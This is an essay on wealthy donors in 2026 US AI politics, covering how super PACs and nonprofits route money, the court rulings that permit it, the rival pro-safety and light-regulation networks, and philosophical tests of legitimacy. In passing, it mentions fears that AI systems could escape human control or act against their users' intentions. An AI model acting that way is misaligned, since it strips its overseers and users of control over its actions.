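# Wealthy donors in AI safety politics: counterweight to industry money or rule by the rich?

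## How private money enters American elections and who is spending it on AI

In the 2026 United States midterm elections, two small groups of rich people and companies funded opposing campaigns about artificial intelligence. Safety donors funded campaigns for AI regulation, largely because they fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Light-regulation donors funded campaigns for fewer rules, or for a single national rulebook that would override state laws. Some donors in both groups own shares in AI companies.

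The two groups opposed each other in the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. One candidate, state assemblyman Alex Bores, had co-sponsored a state AI safety law. Groups tied to investors in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, spent heavily to defeat him, while groups backed by its rival Anthropic spent heavily to help him. Together they spent more than $15 million on the primary, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI*.

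Both sides worked through the same kinds of organisation, and election law treats them alike. Anyone who objects to one side because a few rich people bought a louder voice has to explain why the objection doesn't apply to the other. The law therefore doesn't settle whether the safety donors' spending is more democratically legitimate than the spending it opposes, but it does determine how much each side can spend and how much voters can find out about it.

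### Where a gift of $1 million can go

Suppose an engineer who grew rich on company shares wants to spend $1 million supporting one candidate for the House of Representatives because of the candidate's views on AI.

The engineer could first give directly to a candidate's campaign. These gifts, known as "hard money", have strict limits, which the Federal Election Commission (FEC) administers. In 2025–26 one person may give one candidate $3,500 per election, according to the FEC's *Contribution limits*. Primary and general elections count separately, so she can give a candidate $7,000. At that rate, she would need to back about 143 candidates to use up her million dollars. Each campaign reports her gift, and voters can look it up. Federal law bans corporate gifts to candidates.

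The engineer may give more to a political party than to a candidate. The limit is $44,300 a year to the general account of each of the party's three national committees, or $132,900 in all. Since June 2026, the party may spend without limit in consultation with her candidate. But if she earmarks her gift for that candidate, the law counts it as a gift to the candidate, and the $3,500 limit applies.

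She can also spend the whole million herself. An "independent expenditure" pays for an advertisement or other message that openly urges people to vote for or against a particular candidate, and the spender must arrange it without the candidate or the party. The FEC's *Making independent expenditures* lists no limit on the amount, but it requires the engineer to file reports with the FEC and to give her full name in the ad as the person who paid. This is the most transparent of the routes, because a voter who sees the ad knows whose money it was without looking anything up.

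Big donors usually prefer a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections so long as it does not coordinate with candidates. It can accept the engineer's full million, or the same sum from a corporation or trade union, but it may not give any of it to a candidate. It must name its donors in its filings, but its ads have to carry only the committee's name. A viewer in Colorado or North Carolina therefore sees "Jobs and Democracy" or "Think Big", two AI super PACs whose names don't mention AI. If the donor listed in a filing is another organisation, the person who first supplied the money may not appear anywhere. The Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* pointed out this gap ten years ago.

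The organisation is often a 501(c)(4), a nonprofit named after a section of the tax code. Officially a "social welfare" organisation, it may lobby without limit and may do election work as long as that isn't its primary activity. *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2025), a legal guide for members of Congress, explains that this restriction is vague. The tax authorities decide case by case, weighing money, staff time, equipment and the purpose of each activity, and Congress has for years forbidden them to spend funds on writing a clearer rule.

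The nonprofit generally does not have to tell the public who its donors are. Since 2020, as Chung notes, it has not had to report their names to the tax authorities either; it reports the size of each large gift and keeps the names in its own records in case an inspector asks. So the engineer's $1 million can go to a nonprofit that spends most of it on lobbying and public education and sends the rest to a super PAC. The super PAC's filing then shows the nonprofit's name, not the engineer's. This is "dark money", election spending whose original source voters cannot see. The Joint Committee on Taxation's *Present Law and Background Relating to the Federal Tax Treatment* suggests anonymity as one explanation for these nonprofits' growing role in campaigns. The main safety network and the main light-regulation network each include a nonprofit of this kind.

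All the unlimited routes require independence from the candidate, which is judged by a three-part test. An ad is coordinated, and so counts as a contribution subject to the ordinary limits, if an outsider pays for it, its content falls into certain categories (such as an open appeal to vote for someone), and the outsider and the campaign have had certain kinds of contact. A request from the candidate meets the contact requirement, as does the candidate's real involvement in choosing the message, audience or timing, or a substantial discussion of what the campaign needs. A consultant who worked for the candidate in the previous 120 days can also meet it by bringing inside information to the outsider.

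These standards leave sizeable gaps. Most of them exempt information from public sources, including the candidate's own website, so a super PAC can read there what the campaign would otherwise have had to tell it privately. The FEC also lets candidates coordinate with super PACs on paid canvassing, one of the decisions that the Campaign Legal Center's *From Dysfunctional to Destructive* (2025) criticises. The engineer's million could therefore pay for door-knocking that the candidate's staff helped to plan.

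### Why the courts permit it

These rules, which strictly limit gifts to candidates but little else, date from *Buckley v. Valeo* in 1976. Congress had limited both giving and spending. The Supreme Court upheld the limits on gifts to candidates and the disclosure rules, but struck down limits on spending, including a $1,000 cap on independent expenditures. A large gift to a candidate can be part of a bargain, but the Court thought that someone who spends money without coordinating with the candidate is much less likely to get a promise in return. Defenders of the law had also argued that spending limits would even out the candidates' resources. The FEC's *Buckley v. Valeo* records that the Court rejected this argument too.

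The first part of that reasoning is open to doubt, since a member of Congress knows who spent $1 million on her behalf even if they never spoke. The Court nonetheless built on it in *Citizens United v. FEC*, in January 2010, which gave corporations the same freedom to spend independently and overruled *Austin*, an earlier decision that had allowed bans on such spending. The *Austin* court had worried about "the corrosive and distorting effects of immense aggregations of wealth" that bear little relation to public support for a company's ideas. People now make nearly the same complaint about AI money. According to the FEC's summary, the 2010 majority held that acting on the *Austin* court's concern would interfere with an open marketplace of ideas. Five of the nine justices joined that part of the ruling, while eight joined the part that upheld disclosure, according to USAFacts' *Citizens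 United v. FEC definition*.

Two months later, the federal appeals court in Washington opened the way for super PACs in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*. It reasoned that if independent spending cannot corrupt, neither can a gift to a group that only spends independently. The court struck down the limit on such gifts, then $5,000 a year from one person. As in the earlier ruling, it kept the reporting rules because the public has an interest in knowing who pays for speech about a candidate (FEC, 2010).

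The Supreme Court went further on June 30, in the middle of the 2026 campaign, when it struck down the limits on what parties may spend in coordination with their candidates in *NRSC v. FEC*. The limit had been $65,300 for most House races. Lawyers for the Democratic Party had defended the limits, warning that "the potential for actual or apparent corruption is obvious" (OPB, *Supreme Court strikes down limits on political party spending*, 2026). The practical change for AI donors is modest. The ruling left in force the ban on coordination by super PACs and nonprofits, and Hong, Ricciardelli and colleagues (*NRSC v. FEC*, 2026) expect these groups to stay popular with large donors because gifts to parties are still capped and corporations cannot make them.

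According to the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026), the justices said that they no longer accept a donor's "undue influence" as a ground for restricting campaign money. Only corruption, in the narrow sense of exchanging money for official acts, or the appearance of it can justify restrictions. It may be a good argument that a handful of AI investors, or a handful of people who fear AI, have too much say in American politics, but the Court will not accept it as a reason for limits.

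### What the donors are fighting over

Safety donors worry that advanced AI systems could help people build weapons of mass destruction or escape human control, with human extinction as the worst outcome. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is, but these donors think it likely enough to justify binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models.

Congress has not passed such rules, but some states have. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act), which Bores co-sponsored, requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. California enacted a comparable law in 2025. Donors who favour light regulation object that companies will end up with fifty sets of rules. An early ad against Bores warned of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules". Its sponsors favour preemption, in which a federal law overrides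 state laws on the same subject.

Federal preemption of state laws has been the main legislative fight over AI since 2025. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. President Trump then tried to preempt state laws without Congress, signing an executive order in December 2025 that directed the Justice Department to challenge them in court. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt at preemption since then and argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase a state's law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

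On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the most ambitious compromise, a 269-page draft that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and, in return, required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026), and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterms but thinks a federal standard could follow.

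The draft shows that a politician can support both preemption and regulation. The largest light-regulation super PAC says it supports federal regulation (Curi, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*). The leading safety nonprofit opposes freezing state laws "without adequate federal safeguards", so on paper the two could support the same bill if its safeguards were good enough. They differ over how strict a federal law must be before it overrides state laws. That difference is large in practice while Congress is deadlocked, because preemption alone would remove state rules and put nothing in their place.

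### Three camps

Leading the Future is the main vehicle for donors who want light regulation. Its money comes largely from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, though Brockman withdrew $25 million in the autumn after pressure from tech workers. The network has one super PAC for Democratic candidates (Think Big), one for Republicans (American Mission) and a linked 501(c)(4), Build American AI. Its stated mission is to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China get ahead in AI, as well as "those who support that agenda". Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, describes the aim of the industry's super PACs as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push for them. The method draws heavily on the cryptocurrency industry's 2024 campaign. Meta runs a separate set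 of super PACs that also oppose state AI bills.

Public First is the safety donors' counterpart, and its structure is much the same. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, lead its central organization, a 501(c)(4) called Public First Action. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* lists three affiliated super PACs, one for Democrats (Jobs and Democracy), one for Republicans (Defending Our Values) and one that is bipartisan. The network wants binding rules for the leading AI companies, with support from both parties. Its best-known funder, Anthropic, is one of those companies. For that reason, the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) places Anthropic and OpenAI in the same small group that spends money to shape the rules it will have to follow.

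A third camp campaigns against AI-industry money itself. The Democratic operatives Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix launched a super PAC, Guardrails Alliance, in June 2026. Its first funds came from tech employees, unions and parents, according to Constantin (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance*. Karthik Ganapathy and Rob Flaherty, a veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign, lead a second group, Tomorrow Together. Supporters of both groups want stricter rules, and a widely used spending tracker lists the groups as "pro-safety" alongside Public First. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, thinks the label hides a real difference. In her account, these groups care less about runaway AI than about who controls it, and they want to make the industry's money so unpopular that candidates won't want it.

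That principle should cover Anthropic's money as well as OpenAI's. Guardrails Alliance's first general-election ads don't show whether it does, because Leading the Future had backed all three of the candidates they opposed, Curi reports. The group spent $1.2 million on the ads, which targeted two Republicans and a Democrat.

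## What political theory says about wealthy people's influence on elections

The Supreme Court no longer accepts rich donors' undue influence as a reason to restrict campaign money, but many political philosophers think this influence is the main thing wrong with such money. They disagree about what makes influence undue. This matters for AI donors because the answer determines whether a good cause can make a large donation more acceptable.

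Both sides' spending is legal, so "legitimate" has to mean more than "legal". Roughly, spending is legitimate if the people who lose the election could still regard it as fair. Philosophers and judges have given four main accounts of when they could: when everyone has a similar chance of influence, when politicians depend on voters instead of funders, when everyone is free to speak, or when the results are good.

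### Equal influence

John Rawls gave the classic statement of the egalitarian view in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and in a later lecture reprinted in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He accepted that most freedoms, such as the freedom to travel, are worth more to people with money, but he made an exception for political freedoms. He argued that a just society must guarantee their "fair value", meaning that people with similar talent and motivation should have roughly the same chance of influencing policy or winning office, however rich or poor they are.

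Rawls singled out politics because attention and offices are limited. Voters will watch only so many ads and a district elects only one representative, so when one person gains influence, everyone else has less. If an engineer has $1 million to spend and a nurse in the same district, who cares and knows as much about AI, can spare $50, the engineer can buy 20,000 times as much advertising. On Rawls's account, this is unfair regardless of the ads' content.

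He also thought that a democracy could limit campaign spending, as long as the limits did not favour any political doctrine or burden some groups more than others. A law that limited spending by Leading the Future but not by Public First, or the reverse, would fail that condition.

Thomas Christiano, a philosopher at the University of Arizona, gives one of the fullest arguments against making an exception for donors who happen to be right. In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), he starts from the fact that people disagree about justice, and that everyone's judgment is fallible and leans towards their own interests and experience. An engineer may see dangers in AI that a nurse misses, but may not know what the nurse knows about AI in hospitals. If the engineer takes a bigger say because she feels sure of her views, she treats the nurse's judgment as worth less than her own. Christiano concludes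 that people who disagree must give everyone an equal say if they are all to see that they are being treated as equals.

In a later essay, "Money in Politics" (2012), Christiano described how wealth turns into power. Donors can trade money for favours, decide which candidates can run at all, or pay to shape what voters and legislators think. Firms can also influence a government without donating, because officials worry about where they will invest. AI companies have plenty of this power, so even a complete ban on their campaign money would leave them with more say than an ordinary voter.

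Critics of this view point out that some people always have more influence than others. A newspaper columnist has more than a plumber, for example, and that is no reason to silence her. In a 1987 essay on political equality, Ronald Dworkin argued that making everyone equally influential would mean holding back anyone who is unusually persuasive. He thought the better complaint about rich people's influence was that they had an unfair share of the wealth to begin with. Joshua Cohen's "Money, Politics, Political Equality" (2001) defended equal opportunity for influence, which is easier to reconcile with the columnist's greater influence. Her readers can stop reading her, but a donor can pay to show an ad to people who never asked for it. This distinction is a stronger objection to television ads than to donor-funded research reports that people choose to read.

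None of these philosophers gives the donor's cause any weight. Even Dworkin's objection only moves the question to where the fortune came from, and much of the money on both sides of this dispute came from the growth of AI companies. An egalitarian can still say that one side is worse because it spends more or because fewer people supply its money, but she can't excuse a side's spending because its policy is better.

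### Dependence on funders

Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard, is more worried about whom politicians depend on. In *Republic, Lost* (2011) he argued that the framers of the Constitution wanted the House of Representatives to depend, in the words of *The Federalist*, on "the people alone". Fundraising makes its members depend on donors too. Candidates must first do well with a small group of funders, and only those who succeed get a serious hearing from voters. Politicians who spend hours every week calling donors learn to see issues as donors see them. Lessig calls the result corruption of the institution, even if every member is honest.

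The group of funders is small. In the 2024 federal elections, 300 billionaires and their immediate families gave more than $3 billion, or 19 percent of all contributions, according to a New York Times analysis that E.J. Dionne cites in a column reposted by the League of Women Voters.

Super PACs have also made fear a source of influence, since a politician may change her behaviour to please a group that has never given her anything. John O'Farrell, a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz until 2025, thinks his former colleagues are counting on this. In *We Can't Let My Former V.C. Colleagues Buy Off Our Democracy* (2026), he interprets their campaign against Alex Bores as a warning to every other legislator who might regulate AI. Brad Carson of Public First has pledged to enter any competitive race in which Leading the Future spends, according to The Information's *How One Silicon Valley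 Congressman is Trying Get AI Mega Money Out*. A legislator who wants to regulate AI might welcome the pledge, but she then depends on Carson's donors for protection.

Lessig's argument therefore also applies to both safety donors and industry donors, though depending on funders should do more damage when funders and voters want different things. If most voters want strict AI rules, a legislator who depends on safety donors will vote much as she would if she depended on voters alone. Public support for those rules therefore matters somewhat, but not a great deal, because next year the same donors may want something that voters don't.

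Richard Hasen, an election-law scholar, thinks this shows that Lessig's account is really an equality argument. He argues that complaining that funders don't resemble the people amounts to complaining that some citizens have more influence than others, which the Court has rejected as a complaint. Lessig replied that the founding generation used "corruption" to mean improper dependence, so judges who care about original meaning should accept his argument without any appeal to equality, though so far they haven't.

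Although Lessig dislikes super PACs, he started one in 2014. Mayday PAC supported candidates who promised to reduce the power of big donors, and its slogan was "Embrace the irony".

Lessig's current proposal to rein in super PACs would affect every large donor in the AI fight. In *We Don't Need to End Citizens United to Rein in Super PACs*, Lessig (2026) argues that the real mistake was the appeals court's decision in *SpeechNow* to allow unlimited gifts to super PACs. He thinks the judges overlooked the possibility of a corrupt deal between the donor and the candidate. For example, a candidate could promise a vote in return for a donor's $1 million gift to a super PAC, even if the super PAC then spends the money without consulting her.

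Bob Bauer, a former White House counsel, proposes a narrower plan that is also meant to prevent corruption. In *The Politics of AI*, Bauer (2026) points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell services to the government, and that a 1940 law bars federal contractors from political giving. The ban currently does little, because corporations were already forbidden to give to candidates, so it mostly affects partnerships and sole proprietors. Bauer wants Congress to strengthen it and thinks the Supreme Court would probably uphold a carefully written version. He treats the rival companies alike, regardless of their aims. He also notes that AI executives have given millions of their own money, and Congress would have to write the law broadly to cover those donations.

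### Free speech

The *Buckley* court reasoned that reaching a large audience costs money, so a cap on spending limits how much people can say and how many others can hear it. The government therefore needs a very strong reason to impose one. Preventing corruption could be such a reason, but the court rejected the idea of restricting some voices to strengthen others. It called that idea "wholly foreign to the First Amendment", because the amendment is supposed to let voters hear from as many competing sources as possible and judge for themselves.

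Bradley Smith, a former chairman of the FEC, defended this position in *Unfree Speech* (2001). He argued that sitting politicians write the limits and have an obvious interest in rules that hurt challengers. He also argued that limits on money shift power towards people with other kinds of influence, such as those who own newspapers or are already famous, and that unpopular causes sometimes need a rich patron to get started. Defenders of large donations often cite Eugene McCarthy's 1968 campaign against President Johnson, which a handful of wealthy opponents of the Vietnam War paid for when the party's usual donors wouldn't.

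The McCarthy example is probably the best precedent for safety donors. A warning about a danger that hasn't yet arrived has no natural base of wealthy supporters, and someone has to pay for the first ads. But the precedent protects their opponents equally, so anyone who relies on *Buckley* to defend Public First's donors also has to defend Greg Brockman's millions.

Rawls thought *Buckley* was badly mistaken. In the 1960s the Court had required electoral districts of equal population, so that no citizen's vote would count for much more than another's, and he could not see why judges who cared about equal votes should be indifferent to bought influence. A defender of *Buckley* can answer that a vote is a share of power, while an ad is only an attempt to persuade. That answer is reasonable, but it assumes that people on the other side also get a chance to persuade.

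The Court has made one way of ensuring this much more difficult. Arizona used to give publicly funded candidates extra money when a privately funded opponent or an outside group outspent them. In 2011 the Court struck down the scheme, ruling that it penalised the people whose spending triggered the payments. A candidate attacked by a super PAC now has to rely mostly on help from wealthy supporters.

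A right to spend money on elections doesn't settle whether spending it is legitimate in the wider sense. *Buckley* limits the government's power to restrict such spending, but citizens can accept that limit and still hold it against a candidate that one family paid for most of the ads supporting her.

### Good results

Donors who are confident in their cause tend to find the last account the most attractive. The philosopher Richard Arneson has argued since the 1990s that nobody has a basic right to an equal share of political power. He holds that a way of governing is legitimate if it leads to better and fairer outcomes over time than the alternatives would. He thinks people should support democracy because it usually meets this standard, but he would see nothing wrong with some inequality of influence if it led to better decisions.

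On this account, the cause does matter. If advanced AI threatens millions of lives and the laws that Public First supports would reduce the danger, its spending is justified and Leading the Future's is harmful. But someone who thinks the danger is remote and that heavy regulation would slow medical research can apply the same theory and get the opposite result. Each side's supporters will conclude that their own billionaires are the legitimate ones. The election was supposed to help decide whether AI needs strict regulation, so an argument that assumes the answer can't show the losing side that the process was fair.

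Arneson's own version supports donors less than it first appears to, because he judges an institution by how it works when everyone can use it. An election law couldn't allow unlimited spending only for donors with correct opinions. The rule that lets the engineer spend $1 million on AI safety also lets cryptocurrency investors spend tens of millions to protect their industry. To defend that rule by its results, she would have to show that policy gets better on average, not just on AI, when rich people with strong convictions can spend as they like.

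David Estlund, a philosopher at Brown University, objects to rule by the wise in *Democratic Authority* (2008): "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Someone's expertise is a reason to listen to her, but it doesn't follow that she should have more power than people who reasonably don't recognise her as an expert.

In an earlier essay, "Political Quality" (2000), however, Estlund argued that holding everyone to the same small amount of political activity could leave the whole public worse informed, and that some inequality may be worth accepting if it improves debate. This reasoning would favour donors who pay for ads or research that explain the arguments about AI. It would be much harder to defend the attack ads against Bores this way, since according to O'Farrell they hardly mentioned AI and focused on claims about his earlier work on immigration enforcement technology.

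### Giving as a form of power

Safety donors often describe their spending as public-spirited giving. Anthropic (2026) began the announcement of its $20 million donation to Public First Action with the risks of AI: automated cyberattacks, help with making dangerous weapons, and models that act against their users' intentions and outside their control. According to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, the company later said that it had given the money for public education about AI policy and had barred its use to influence federal elections. Those terms make the gift look more like philanthropy than a campaign contribution, but philanthropy is open to criticism too. Over the past decade, a group of political theorists has argued that it is itself a way of exercising power.

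Rob Reich of Stanford University started much of this debate with *Just Giving* (2018). A large foundation uses private money to shape public life, and the people it affects can't vote its directors out or take their business elsewhere. The public also subsidises it through the donor's tax deduction. Reich still defends foundations under certain conditions. Companies focus on the next few quarters and politicians on the next election, while a foundation can spend decades on a problem that neither will address. It can test solutions, and voters can then decide whether the government should adopt the ones that work.

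Research on AI safety fits this defence very well. AI safety was for years a neglected, long-term problem, and donors paid for research on it when governments and most companies did not. Election spending fits badly because Reich's argument relies on voters and their representatives to judge what donors have produced, and a donor who pays to choose the representatives is no longer leaving that judgment to others. However, gifts to super PACs and 501(c)(4)s earn no charitable tax deduction, so Reich's complaint about the subsidy mostly doesn't apply to them.

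In *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022), Emma Saunders-Hastings argues that private power can be harmful even when it is used generously. Giving is plutocratic when donors use their wealth to decide matters that citizens ought to decide together, and paternalistic when donors put their own judgment in place of the judgment of the people they mean to help. Both are faults in the relationship between the donor and other citizens, so neither good intentions nor good results remove them. For example, a billionaire who pushes through a school reform may deny parents a say in it, even if the reform raises test scores.

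Campaign donors on both sides risk being plutocratic in her sense. The charge of paternalism fits safety donors better, at least those who believe voters would demand strict rules if they understood the danger. Companies that spend to protect their profits aren't being paternalistic, but that doesn't count for much in their favour.

Theodore Lechterman applies the argument to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to work out how to do the most good and that did a lot to make AI risk a philanthropic cause. Critics had long complained that its members bought mosquito nets and ignored the political causes of poverty. Defenders such as Brian Berkey answered that the movement's principles don't rule out political reform if it does the most good. In "The Effective Altruist's Political Problem" (2020), Lechterman argues that going into politics raises a new difficulty, because a rich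 person who pays for the best policy still uses wealth to get a larger say than other citizens. A calculation of how much good the money does may not account for that wrong.

An effective altruist could answer that staying out of elections isn't neutral, because it leaves the influence to other donors. This argument relies on countervailing power, the idea that one concentration of power can check another. She could also say that AI policy affects people who can't vote in American elections, such as foreigners and future generations, so an equal say among Americans doesn't give everyone affected an equal say. The second answer is a serious argument, but nobody appointed her to speak for those people. A donor who favors light regulation can also claim to speak for future patients who will need drugs that AI helps to discover.

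### Does the threat of catastrophe justify an exception?

Most people accept that rules can give way in an emergency. Michael Walzer argued in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that even the rules protecting civilians might yield in a "supreme emergency", when a danger is both imminent and horrifying. He thought Nazi Germany posed such a danger to Britain in 1940. If Walzer is right, it seems odd to insist on equal political influence while human extinction is a possibility.

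Safety donors can meet the severity part of Walzer's condition, since no outcome is worse than extinction. Imminence is harder to show, because experts disagree about both the probability and the timing. Walzer was also thinking of a government, which has to answer to the people it protects, whereas a private donor is accountable to nobody when she declares an emergency based on her own reading of a disputed question.

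If a sincere belief in catastrophe entitles a donor to extra influence, it does so for donors on both sides of the AI debate. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the firm behind Leading the Future, wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that slowing AI down would cost lives, and that deaths AI could have prevented, had it been allowed to exist, are "a form of murder". Leading the Future itself warns about China getting ahead.

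A more modest defence is that the donor is only raising the alarm. She needn't claim any right to rule, because campaign spending doesn't override anyone's vote. This defence works well for money spent telling voters about the risks of AI, but poorly when the ads are about something else. *AI Is the New AIPAC* (Andrabi, 2026) describes a North Carolina primary in which a super PAC tied to Anthropic spent over $1.6 million in the final week to help Representative Valerie Foushee. None of the ads mentioned AI. They presented her as an opponent of Trump and of immigration raids. Voters learned nothing from them about a possible AI catastrophe and had no chance to decide whether they believed in it.

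An emergency also excuses only what it makes necessary. Donors may need to spend a lot quickly, but it is hard to see why they would need to hide their names unless they have good reason to fear retaliation. The Supreme Court accepted such a reason in 1958, when it ruled that the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, did not have to give Alabama its membership list. An AI investor who fears angry customers or awkward questions from journalists has a much weaker case.

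Someone who takes AI risk seriously may still be glad the money was there, just as one might be glad that a good king inherited the throne. But approving of the outcome doesn't give people who assess the risk differently any reason to think the donors were entitled to their influence.

### Critics of both sides

The Campaign Legal Center applies the egalitarian argument to the whole industry. Its staff report that AI developers, executives and investors, whom they call "Big AI", gave more than $180 million to industry-affiliated super PACs and dark money groups before the midterms. In their view, unlimited spending has turned American democracy into a plutocracy in which a tiny, well-connected group drowns out everyone else. They mention that some insiders see a real possibility of human extinction, but they make no exception for that reason. They propose stronger disclosure and stricter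 enforcement of the ban on coordination as first steps, but say only an end to unlimited spending would solve the problem.

The study is less convincing when it describes the industry as having one agenda. Public First's money helps candidates who share some of the worries that the study says the industry is silencing. Anthropic, which the study lists among the donors, also says that its gift could not go towards federal elections. The complaint about equality still holds. When wealthy people fund opposite sides, voters hear more than one view of AI, but the donors still choose which views get a national campaign.

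Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district includes much of Silicon Valley, objects to both networks for more practical reasons. In April 2026 his staff learned from a reporter that Leading the Future was about to endorse him. They told the group he would accept the endorsement but didn't want its money. "There's nobody who can say, 'Sam's doing their bidding,'" he told The Information. He thinks millions of corporate dollars put voters off and don't improve AI's reputation. Even if OpenAI and Anthropic have no part in the super PACs' strategy, he says, donations on this scale make the companies look as though they are trying to buy elections.

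Liccardo does not object to tech money as such. His own committee, Innovation for Good, takes gifts of up to $5,000 from people who work at companies such as Google, Oracle and OpenAI, and reports the source and use of every dollar. Together with his fundraisers, it had raised about $1.1 million for other Democrats by June. The nurse can't afford to give $5,000 either, but that is a two-hundredth of what the engineer could give to a super PAC. Ro Khanna, who represents a neighbouring district, goes further. He told San José Spotlight that he takes no PAC money and is leading a bill with Representative Summer Lee to ban super PACs.

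O'Farrell understands the impulse behind Public First but doesn't support its spending either, because "huge political spending is toxic to our democracy". He would like the industry to pay for university courses on AI for politicians and the public, and for institutes that study how to share the economic gains. Reich's questions about who controls a foundation would also apply to these courses and institutes. O'Farrell discloses that he still holds large investments in AI. He also says he may spend his own money on exposing the AI lobby, which illustrates how hard it is to oppose this kind of spending effectively without doing a little of it.

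Andrabi is the harshest of these critics. He compares AI money with the pro-Israel lobby's spending, complains that each company tries to pass itself off as the good one, and wants the left to oppose them all. He has a stake in the dispute because he works for Justice Democrats, which had backed Foushee's opponent. But his argument doesn't depend on that, and a supporter of AI regulation who objects to Leading the Future's unrelated attack ads ought to be uncomfortable with the Foushee ads too.

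### Five tests

The theories point to five things people can check to compare the donors' legitimacy without first deciding who is right about AI. The donors disagree about that question, so it can't settle which of them are more legitimate. Both sides can do well or badly on each of the five, to different degrees.

Concentration, meaning how few people supply how much of the money, matters most to egalitarians and to Lessig. If a network raises $50 million from five people, each of them has a much larger say than if it had raised the same sum from 50,000. Company gifts need particular care, because a few executives may have decided on them even if thousands of people own the shares.

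Disclosure has the widest support. Egalitarians want it, and the Court has upheld it even while striking down limits on spending. Disclosure should let ordinary voters find out, before they vote, who first supplied the money. A filing that names only a nonprofit doesn't identify the original donor, and one that appears after election day comes too late to inform votes in that election.

Public support for a donor's cause matters somewhat on Lessig's view, because funders who want what voters want pull politicians less far from the public's wishes. Rawls would give it less weight, since he would object to rich people having more political influence even when they use it for a popular cause. Public support is also easy to overstate, because a majority may favour regulating AI in general but have no opinion on the bill a donor is paying to promote, or not care enough for it to change anyone's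 vote.

Self-interest matters both to corruption and to Christiano's point that people's judgment leans towards what suits them. A donor who would profit from the policy she supports deserves more suspicion than one who would lose by it. This is harder to judge for AI companies, because a rule that costs the whole industry money may still give one firm an advantage by hurting its rivals more. Molly White, a researcher and critic of the tech industry, told Michigan Public that the political fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". Not profiting from a policy doesn't entitle a donor to extra influence either, since Saunders-Hastings argues that selfless people can also be plutocrats.

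The idea of openness to reply comes from defenders of free speech, who trust voters to sort good arguments from bad once they have heard both. For that to work, the other side needs an argument to answer and enough money and time to answer it. Leading the Future's ads about immigration enforcement gave Bores no argument about AI to rebut, and a super PAC that spends $1.6 million in the last week of a primary leaves the other candidate only a few days to find the money for a response.

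## The argument that one donor's money can offset another's

A candidate who needs money to answer an attack can look for rich supporters of her own, and some safety donors say this is why they give. They argue that AI investors have already taken a bigger say than ordinary voters have, and that money on the other side pushes a politician back to where voters would have put her. They don't claim to deserve a bigger say themselves. If their argument is right, a large donation can make politics more equal even though it comes from a rich person.

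The idea is old, but most of the writers who developed it had something other than two groups of millionaires in mind.

### From Madison to mass membership

James Madison described the problem in *The Federalist 10*, a November 1787 essay urging New Yorkers to ratify the Constitution. He defined a faction as a group of citizens united by a passion or interest that conflicts with other people's rights or the good of the whole community. He thought unequal property was the most common cause of factions, and that "a monied interest" grew up in every civilised nation. Because he believed a government could get rid of factions only by abolishing liberty or giving everyone the same opinions, he looked for ways to control the harm they did.

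Madison worried less about small factions than large ones, because a majority could defeat a minority's plans "by regular vote". He thought a large republic would guard against a majority faction because it contains so many interests that they can seldom combine to oppress anyone. A few months later, in *The Federalist 51*, he applied similar reasoning to the branches of government, arguing that each official needed both the legal power and a personal motive to resist the others. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote, adding that people use "opposite and rival interests" in this way in both private and public life.

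Safety donors can fairly cite that remark, but the rest of Madison's argument supports them less. He wanted many competing interests, and the AI campaigns have two or three. He also treated rivalry between officials as a backup to control by voters. His confidence that voters could defeat a minority faction assumed they would recognise what it wanted, and an industry can avoid putting its wishes to a vote by running ads that never mention its business.

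The economist John Kenneth Galbraith gave the idea its modern name in *American Capitalism* (1952; chapter reprinted in *The Essential Galbraith*, 2001). Economists had expected competitors to restrain big companies. Galbraith argued that where a few firms dominate an industry and avoid undercutting each other, the restraint comes from customers and suppliers. He called this countervailing power, and he thought that concentrated power tends to produce it. As late as the early 1920s, for example, steel companies worked men twelve hours a day, seventy-two hours a week. Workers had reason to organise against that power, and a strong union could win a share of the companies' profits. Large retail chains similarly restrained manufacturers by threatening to take their orders elsewhere.

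In Galbraith's account, countervailing power belongs to the people whom the original power affects. Employees and customers of AI companies would qualify, and people who live next to data centres might. Anthropic's opposition to OpenAI's investors would count as competition instead, because the two companies are on the same side of the market.

He didn't think ordinary people had to do the organising themselves, though. He thought American chain stores protected shoppers about as well as Scandinavia's consumer cooperatives did. A safety donor could see herself as the chain store, acting for a public too scattered to organise. But a store that pockets the savings loses customers to a cheaper rival, and a donor faces no such penalty when her priorities drift away from the public's.

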